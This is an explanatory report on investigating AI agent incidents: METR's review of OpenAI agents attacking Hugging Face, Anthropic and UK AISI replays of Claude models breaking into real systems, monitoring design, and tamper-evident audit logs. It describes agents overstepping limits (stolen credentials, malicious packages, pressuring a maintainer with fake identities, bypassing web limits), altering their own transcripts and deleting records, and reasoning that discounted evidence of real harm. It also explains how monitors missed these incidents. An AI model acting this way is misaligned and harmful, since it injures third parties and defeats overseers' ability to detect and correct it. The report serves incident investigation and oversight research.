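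The investigators caught mistakes in Sol's work. Sol left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In another case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was.

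Wijk and colleagues write that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They found no sign that Sol lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

The investigators could check the number of messages, and the share with a known author, against the records, but their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans rests largely on Sol's judgement. A model that judged the excerpts too leniently would produce the same finding even if deception were common. People could have independently labelled a random sample of excerpts to measure how often Sol was wrong. A model from another developer could also have read the same excerpts, much as Hugging Face used an unrelated model on its own evidence.

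### Altered transcripts as evidence

An automated search found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed several cases that the investigators found by other means. Every alteration they found was a small test and easy to recognise, so the main account of the attack is probably still accurate. More careful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript, but the investigators doubt that it happened because they would expect to have also seen some attempts of intermediate skill.

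Investigators therefore need a second record to check a transcript against, just as the sandbox log could be checked against Hugging Face's own logs. Without one, the absence of an action from a transcript is weak evidence that the agent did not take it.

The investigators' second record was the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the service that stored it, so an earlier copy would have been better evidence. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but they had no transcripts from the week before the copy. They think it unlikely that agents changed the board substantially, but they cannot rule it out.

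### What a root-cause investigation needs

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. The proposal calls for AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents, and for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access that METR considers necessary. The table matches each kind of access to the questions investigators could best answer with it.

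| Access | Questions it helps to answer | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models involved | Would the agents do this again, or do something worse, in a similar situation? | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts and environments | What did the agents do, how did their reasoning change, and did they deceive people or collude? | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
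| Interviews with staff | Under what conditions did the incident occur, and which safeguards were active? | Nine researchers, mostly on the agents' behaviour and the data |
| Searches of training data | How often did similar incidents occur in training, and did training reward them? | None |

METR would also like ablation tests, in which developers remove part of the training data and check whether the behaviour changes. These could show which part of the training was responsible, but they require retraining a model. METR accepts that an investigation on this scale could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

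About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI told the investigators that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", even for its own staff. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had broken into another company, but it means nobody can currently test whether the model would behave the same way with a different task or after OpenAI's planned corrections. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy, a later investigation could still run it in isolation.

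Investigators can infer a possible cause from transcripts but may be unable to confirm it. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. A search of the training data could have tested this, but the question was outside the agreed scope.

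### Were the terms too narrow?

Critics objected to the short period, the fixed list of questions, the lack of access to the main model and the reliance on Sol. Some refused to call the review independent because OpenAI could redact the text and would decide whether to invite the same people after the next incident. They thought OpenAI had gained credit for outside scrutiny without accepting much of it.

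The investigators defend early, voluntary access. They arrived before OpenAI had finished its own inquiry, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. They consider this an excellent precedent and worry that harsher treatment would lead other companies to keep outsiders away.

The critics are right that the review cannot explain why the models behaved as they did. Its findings about the attack itself are much stronger, and the dates it covered included the entire intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI also deserves some credit for twice inviting the investigators back after they reported gaps in the data, but it was free to refuse. If it had refused on 12 August, the public would have received a review based on about 30% of the relevant activity. Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so the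 release of both documents on the same day does not mean that one confirms the other.

### METR's agreements with Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given METR broader terms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Under their agreement, METR has eight weeks to investigate these incidents, with an option to extend, and can see transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. Anthropic also lets its employees share confidential information with METR.

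In August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts for it under the agreement when they noticed a set that their own search had missed. They found the fourth incident in that set.

METR does not seem to have published its findings on these incidents by early December. Its October and November reviews cover Anthropic's August Risk Report instead, but they show how the terms of review have changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

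The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company would probably prefer that such a finding not be published, so its publication is some evidence that METR can express disagreement.

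In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, quotes the new publication terms. Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. By contrast, OpenAI had been entitled to redact anything non-public.

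### Regular audits and compulsory investigations

A regular audit can look for problems earlier than an accident investigation, which depends on someone noticing the accident. METR's nearest equivalent to a regular audit is its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models for the report, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies instead of individual products and intends to repeat the assessment periodically. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The companies took part voluntarily and decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

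Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants.

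His point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Stricter rules on social ties could exclude many of the few people able to interpret this kind of evidence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses, so it avoids one conflict of interest that ordinary auditors have, but it needed free computing from OpenAI to get through the transcripts.

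Anthropic and other companies have promised, in an agreement with the White House, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Some critics of the OpenAI review instead want the law to require an outside investigation of any incident above a set level of severity. They cite the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes and can compel companies to hand over records. With similar powers, an investigator at OpenAI could have chosen the dates, demanded the training data and arranged controlled tests of the main model. The law would still have to protect trade secrets and details that could help other attackers.

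A legal requirement to admit investigators would also remove their main reason for holding back, the fear that the next company will not invite them. But it could give companies a new reason to keep fewer records, so the law would have to specify what they must store.

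## Searching and replaying transcripts at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for incidents that nobody had noticed, whereas the outside investigators at OpenAI read transcripts of an attack that two companies already knew about. In July and August 2026, Anthropic found four break-ins at other organisations. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then replayed parts of transcripts to find out why one restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking real targets.

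### Three break-ins in 141,006 runs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search of 141,006 stored runs. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day, after finding suspicious transcripts, and by the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs.

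All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
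- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic wrote to the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, so without the transcripts they might never have learned of them. Anthropic had held the evidence since the earliest run in April, but it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched only some high-risk tests live and generally reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviewed one transcript in 100 at random, it would have about a 6% chance of picking at least one of six particular runs.

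### The set that the first search missed

Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts to save time, and the agents missed a set that staff later came across while gathering material for METR. That set contained the fourth break-in, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

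The transcripts of this incident never reached the detector, so a more sensitive detector would not have found it. A complete inventory would reveal this kind of gap. A company that records how many runs each test produced can compare that number with the number of transcripts it has searched, much as Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's message board to measure what their data lacked.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. According to Anthropic, the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

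The first stage escalated 1.9% of the transcripts, or 9.2 million, which is still far too many for people to read. If the second stage wrongly flagged just 0.1% of those, staff would have 9,200 false alarms to review. At five minutes each, that would take one person about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks, and five minutes is optimistic for runs that can last more than a day. The four known incidents involved seven runs, so at that rate about one flagged transcript in 1,300 would be from a real incident. One in eight of the Epic alarm's flagged cases was genuine, but sepsis is far more common than these break-ins. It occurred in 7% of the hospital stays, while the known break-ins make up about one transcript in 69 million.

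Anthropic could have cut false alarms by making the second stage stricter, but it might then have missed real cases. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but limited evidence that it missed few others. By the calculation used earlier for agents, four successes in four attempts show with 95% confidence only that the search catches more than 47% of such incidents. Even that figure assumes undiscovered incidents resemble the known ones, which the staff had in mind when they designed the search. A harder test would be to plant invented incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

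### How a replay works

A transcript shows what a model did, but not what it would have done if it had seen different evidence. Investigators can test that by replaying part of the run.

1. They cut the transcript shortly before an important action and discard everything after the cut.
2. They edit the evidence, for instance by making a website look more clearly real, or they add a question, such as whether the model's actions could affect real people. They keep an unedited version for comparison.
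3. They run the model from that point many times. If it tries to use a tool, a second AI model writes a plausible result, so that nothing touches the real internet.
4. An AI grader sorts the continuations, for example by whether the model went ahead, and the investigators compare the rates with and without the edit.

A replay measures how often something happens, so it needs enough samples but does not need a deterministic server that repeats outputs exactly. If a model goes ahead in about half of 100 unedited continuations, the rate in 100 edited ones has to differ by about 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Investigators also need the original weights, so an outsider with only the transcript cannot run the experiment.

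### What changed Mythos 5's behaviour

Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from several points, including one just before the model committed to publishing the package. It also inserted reminders of the task's limits near points where the model had taken harmful actions.

| Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the target was real | The model noted that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but went ahead in about 45% either way |
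| One line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | The model never went ahead by the original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package |
| A reminder of the task's limits just before the next action | The model stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40% |
| No reminder | The model never stopped |

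The first row is the most troubling because the model registered the evidence and continued at the same rate. The rows on reminders suggest part of the reason. The model almost always obeyed an instruction when it came last, but less often when a few turns of the model's own activity followed it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found it in the other two incidents it studied in depth. If the effect is general, a limit stated only at the start of a 30-hour run offers little protection near the end.

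To test how well Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence, Anthropic also showed each tool result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore usually recognise a real website, but did so much less often during a task that depended on the website being fake.

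The model's answers to questions also changed during the run. It acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to its plan, but in close to zero by the time it published the package. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, the model acknowledged the effect in 27% of answers, up from 13%. When investigators asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

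These contradictions show that the answers were unreliable, but not that the model was lying. Anthropic investigated further with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model wrote that the environment was simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

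### Why Anthropic revised its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Claude had been told it had no internet access, and in its reasoning it repeatedly described the systems it encountered as simulated. Anthropic concluded that Claude had believed this, "arguably reasonably".

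By September, Anthropic no longer accepted that account. It attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. A transcript is good evidence of what a model wrote, but it doesn't establish whether those words explain the model's next action. Anthropic could use the replays to test that.

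The replays also undercut an encouraging part of the July report, in which Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped when it recognised a real company. When investigators restarted that model from the same moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, but the original outcome was evidently lucky.

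Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding more proof that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% of replays to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading of pages. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. Treating all three incidents as failures to recognise the real internet would have led to the wrong remedy for this one.

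Anthropic still attributes the incidents partly to how the tests were run. It says that they would not have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended, and that the false statement about internet access may have confused the models. It now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

Replays can identify what influences a model at one moment, but not where the tendency came from. Anthropic searched its training records for the cause and found no single one. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, which gave it a useful comparison. The released version's training left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because staff suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. In a later experiment,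 it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such exercises. The copy's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This experiment resembles the ablation tests that METR has proposed.

### How far to trust a replay

The second AI model that writes the tool results can make mistakes. If a simulated website responds in a way no real one would, the model under test may correctly conclude that the site is fake. Its behaviour is then weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

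The cut also leaves the original model's earlier misconduct in the transcript. A replay that starts at Mythos 5's 67th action includes the 66 actions that had already taken it onto the internet, and a model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it. The choice of starting point can reverse a result. Claude Opus 5 held back every time when Anthropic placed it in the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost never in the research model's transcript. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often Opus 5 would cause such an incident on its own.

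AI graders classified most of the continuations, and Anthropic could not check every classification by hand, so it trusts comparisons more than single rates. If a grader overlooks one harmful action in five, its estimate of how often a model misbehaves will be too low, but this will be true both with and without an edit, so the comparison may still point in the right direction.

Anthropic also built new scenarios that resembled the incidents and ran models through them from the beginning, so that the models were not continuing an old transcript. In the capture-the-flag version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. However, the AI model that ran the scenarios was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Every run with a severely harmful action also included reasoning that the systems or the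 people in it were fake, which was true in these scenarios. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is probably real, but the percentages do not predict how often any of them would attack someone outside a test.

### The British incident

AISI had its own incident in the same week as Anthropic's search. From 25 to 28 July, it compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

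Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes to the project, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

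On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the proposed change, and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the misconduct had begun up to three days earlier. The monitoring was designed to detect suspicious network traffic, not an agent that had left its task. If the agent had caused no odd traffic, AISI might have learned of the attack from the maintainer.

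A faulty prompt led agents in some runs to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. This does not fully explain their behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions also went beyond the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, so an evaluator who ran the test once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

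AISI also reviewed about 40,000 transcripts of older tests, containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a search of that size would wrongly flag about 40 transcripts, which a small team could read in a few days.

### What AISI's replays added

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported AISI's replays of the attack on the software project. When a long run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited that summary just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, adding up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.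 Separately, they asked it whether going ahead would harm anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly prohibited the attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% would be alarming given the explicit prohibition.

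This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the model from continuing by its original route. The placement of the warning may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the most recent tool result, while AISI put its edits in a summary that was further back in the transcript with each turn the model took. Anthropic's reminders lost more than half their effect in three turns, so a warning 20 or 30 turns back might well have very little effect.

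Six of the seven models that AISI replayed, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. Auditors who interview a model about its conduct should therefore expect its answers to be a poor guide to what it will do.

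Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. One was that a maintainer whose project contains instructions for an AI coding assistant must be an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more than any other model, and every one the researchers found, in any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. This is the best evidence that the reasoning was biased rather than merely careless, because random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion.

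The researchers then built 100 new scenarios and measured how often each of eight models attempted the last stage of such an attack. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The figure for Mythos 5.1 is about a hundredth of the 33% in Anthropic's scenario. Anthropic also counted earlier steps, such as faking an identity, so the contrast shows how much a rate depends on both the scenario and the definition of harm.

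A low rate may also have causes other than good behaviour. When GPT-5.5 gave up an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might go further where an attack was easier. The newer Claude models more often cited the limits of the task or the harm, but they also more often suspected a test of their alignment (whether they would act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs. AISI cannot tell how much of the later models' improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret because the model dismissed the tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of runs.

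AISI and Anthropic shared findings while they worked, so their reports are not fully independent. But they replayed different incidents with different edits, and both found that a model could acknowledge the harm and carry on.

### Actions on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed milder cases, from ordinary internal use as well as tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its own web tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the effects as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that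 the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune and The Business Times. The tip was marked as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If a detective had taken the tip seriously, only people at Anthropic could have corrected the mistake, and they may not have known about it for much of that time.

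### Watching a run or reading it afterwards

| Case | How it came to light | Time from the action to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | Alert from general security monitoring | Up to three days |
| False police tip | Anthropic's own checks | About two months, including the time taken to report it |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Search of stored transcripts | Up to three or four months |
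| Break-in by the early Opus 4.6 | Transcripts gathered for METR | About seven months |

Only live monitoring can prevent harm. Since the summer, Anthropic has used a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to leave a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test.

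A live monitor has to flag problems quickly, before the rest of the run is available, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. False alarms are especially hard to avoid in hacking tests. Anthropic ran the filters from its public models over the transcripts of its first three incidents, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, many of them before the model had reached the internet. Those filters would end a legitimate hacking test almost at once. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to give the monitor a statement of what each exercise permits. A person must also act on the alert. In June, OpenAI's staff failed to do so and let a suspicious run continue.

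A later review can use the whole transcript, compare it with others and apply knowledge that nobody had at the time. False alarms take time to read but do not stop any work. If the company kept the transcripts, the review can also cover runs from before anyone thought of the danger, as Anthropic's search did.

Stored transcripts are also useful for testing monitors. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in Anthropic's incidents, although their designers, like OpenAI's, already knew what to look for. An existing monitor that reviews transcripts after a run would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

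The effect was the reverse for the internal research model. The monitor would have caught that incident only because the model's reasoning eventually mentioned the harm. It flagged nothing when it checked the actions alone. A company that stores both the reasoning and the actions can check each transcript with and without the reasoning, and send it to a person if either check raises an alarm.

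## Audit trails that reveal tampering

Anthropic and AISI had no reason to doubt the transcripts they replayed, but the outside investigators at OpenAI could not be as sure of theirs, because agents had altered parts of some. Companies may also have a motive to change a log after an accident. It is hard to stop someone with full control of a computer from editing its files, so engineers try to make logs tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect later changes.

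### A record of a model's whole life

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a tamper-evident audit trail for language models and includes a small program that implements part of it. In one example, a customer follows mortgage advice from a bank's chatbot, and the bank later tells him that the mortgage doesn't suit his income. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was running, with what instructions and settings, and who had approved it. In many companies this information is scattered across training software, configuration files and emails.

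| Stage | What the trail records |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, training settings, approval to start |
| Choice of a base model | Exact version, licence, intended and excluded uses, the person responsible |
| Adaptation and testing | Versions of datasets and prompts, test results, the decision to release |
| Deployment | Which version went live, when, for which users and with what settings |
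| Monitoring | Usage, drift, incidents and repairs |

Software writes most of the records automatically, under names such as FineTuneStart and DeploymentCompleted. People add three kinds of record. An Approval authorises a step, a RiskWaiver permits a limited exception to the usual controls, and an Attestation is a formal statement, for example that the company has a licence for its training data. Ordinary engineering logs usually leave out these decisions. They might show that the bank released the chatbot to all its customers, but not that its risk committee had approved only a trial.

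Each record has fields for an identifier, a timestamp, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and further details. It also identifies the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can retrieve every recorded event for one model. Most of these fields resemble those in an entry under ISO/IEC's logging standard. The last fields are two hashes, which link the record to the one before it, and an optional digital signature.

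### A chain of three records

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a common function whose hashes are 32 bytes long. The same input always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different one. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the end of the sentence gives a hash that begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

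To build a chain, the software calculates each record's hash from the record's contents and the previous record's hash. If H is the hash function, then

h₁ = H(record 1, GENESIS)

h₂ = H(record 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(record 3, h₂)

The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses the fixed word GENESIS in its place. The bank's log might look like this, with invented four-character hashes to keep it readable.

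| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation: version 3 passes its tests | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Approval: version 3, for 500 trial customers | 7c1e | a94f |
| 3 | Deployment: version 3, to all customers | a94f | 30b8 |

After the customer complains, a manager changes record 2 to say "for all customers". An auditor then runs the verification program, which recalculates every hash. Record 1 passes, but the program gets d257 for record 2 instead of the stored a94f and reports the mismatch. If the manager had also replaced the stored hash with d257, record 2 would have passed, but record 3 would have failed because it still lists a94f as the previous hash.

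A manager who controls the whole log can repair that too. He changes the previous hash in record 3 to d257 and recalculates record 3's own hash, which becomes 61ce. Record 3 is the last one, so every check now passes. He needs no password, because anyone can calculate a SHA-256 hash. Signatures would stop a forger who lacks the signing key, but the bank has its own key and could sign the new version.

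An auditor can replay the chain to check whether anyone has altered or shortened the log, but this check is not conclusive if the bank holds the only copy. Ojewale and colleagues write that the check confirms the log is intact, yet their design makes it optional for the bank to send hashes to an outside service.

### A hash in someone else's hands

Suppose the bank had sent its regulator the number of records, three, and the latest hash, 30b8, on the day of the release. The manager's version has 61ce at record 3, so the regulator can see that someone has changed the log. To escape detection, the manager would have to find false records that lead to the same hash, which is practically impossible with full-length hashes. The bank can keep adding records, because the regulator recalculates the chain only as far as record 3. The number of records matters because a chain that stops after record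 2 is also valid.

The regulator does not need to read the log unless there is a dispute. However, a single hash of the log does not show which record changed or what it originally contained. If the regulator has a hash from every day, the first mismatch narrows the search, but only a copy of the original log can recover the original text.

Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes a free program that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's actions. Zorz calls the outsider who stores the count and the latest hash a witness, and warns that if the company that sells the agent runs the witness itself, this "proves integrity to you and nothing to your customer". The program's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to sell a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this point, but the bank's case shows that it is correct. Kuan says the program's early users are mostly engineers and security researchers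 trying it out.

### Finding one record among a million

Checking a record against the latest hash of a chain is slow, because the auditor has to recalculate every link after that record. In a log of 1,048,576 records, that takes about 524,000 hashes on average, or 17 megabytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a tree.

The software first hashes each of four records separately to get A, B, C and D. It hashes A and B together to get E, and C and D together to get F. Finally, it hashes E and F together to get G, the root, which depends on all four records. An outsider holds a copy of G. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the bank hands over the record and two hashes, A and F. The auditor hashes the record to get B, hashes A and B together to get E, hashes E and F together, and checks that the result is G.

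Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In Crosby and Wallach's test with 80 million records, a proof took about 3 kilobytes, while a chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The auditor also receives only the record being checked and some hashes, so the bank can prove what it recorded about one customer without disclosing other customers' records.

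The bank can also prove that today's log still contains all of yesterday's records in the same order. An auditor who has both days' roots needs at most 40 hashes to check this for a log of about a million records.

Crosby and Wallach write that "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log, showing one to the regulator and the other to a customer, and each version would pass every test on its own. The regulator and the customer would discover the fraud only if they compared roots. One remedy is for the operator to publish each root publicly, such as in a newspaper. Auditors do not have to check every root. If they check a random 1%, an operator that falsifies 300 roots has about a 5% chance of escaping detection.

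The tree also lets an operator delete records and prove that it deleted only those it was allowed to. The software can mark the records that must stay, and the hashes higher up then show which parts of the tree contain marked records. The operator can delete the other parts. Border police could use this to delete harmless face matches after six months while proving that they had kept every match that led to a detention.

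### The contents of an agent's audit record

The trail that Ojewale and colleagues designed would show which version of an agent was running, but not the commands the agent gave. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five properties that a record of an agent's actions needs. Its example is an agent that reads customer records and then emails someone information it should not have disclosed.

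| Property | The auditor's question | How a record might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It includes a database query but not what the agent asked for |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier version of the email that a rule blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that sent the email but not the one that assigned the task |
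| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can edit it |

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the company logs. If a person must approve every email an agent sends, but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable and distinguish it from a violation.

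One scheme for grading log integrity has four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a hash chain, and signed records. Signed records rank highest, but an operator that holds the signing key can still rewrite the log and sign it again. An unsigned hash chain would rank lower, but it would protect better against a dishonest operator if a regulator held the latest hash.

Nian and colleagues argue that such records are practical, citing tests of Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers that checks each tool call before it runs and records the decision. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools, and that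 they have not yet fully audited a deployed agent.

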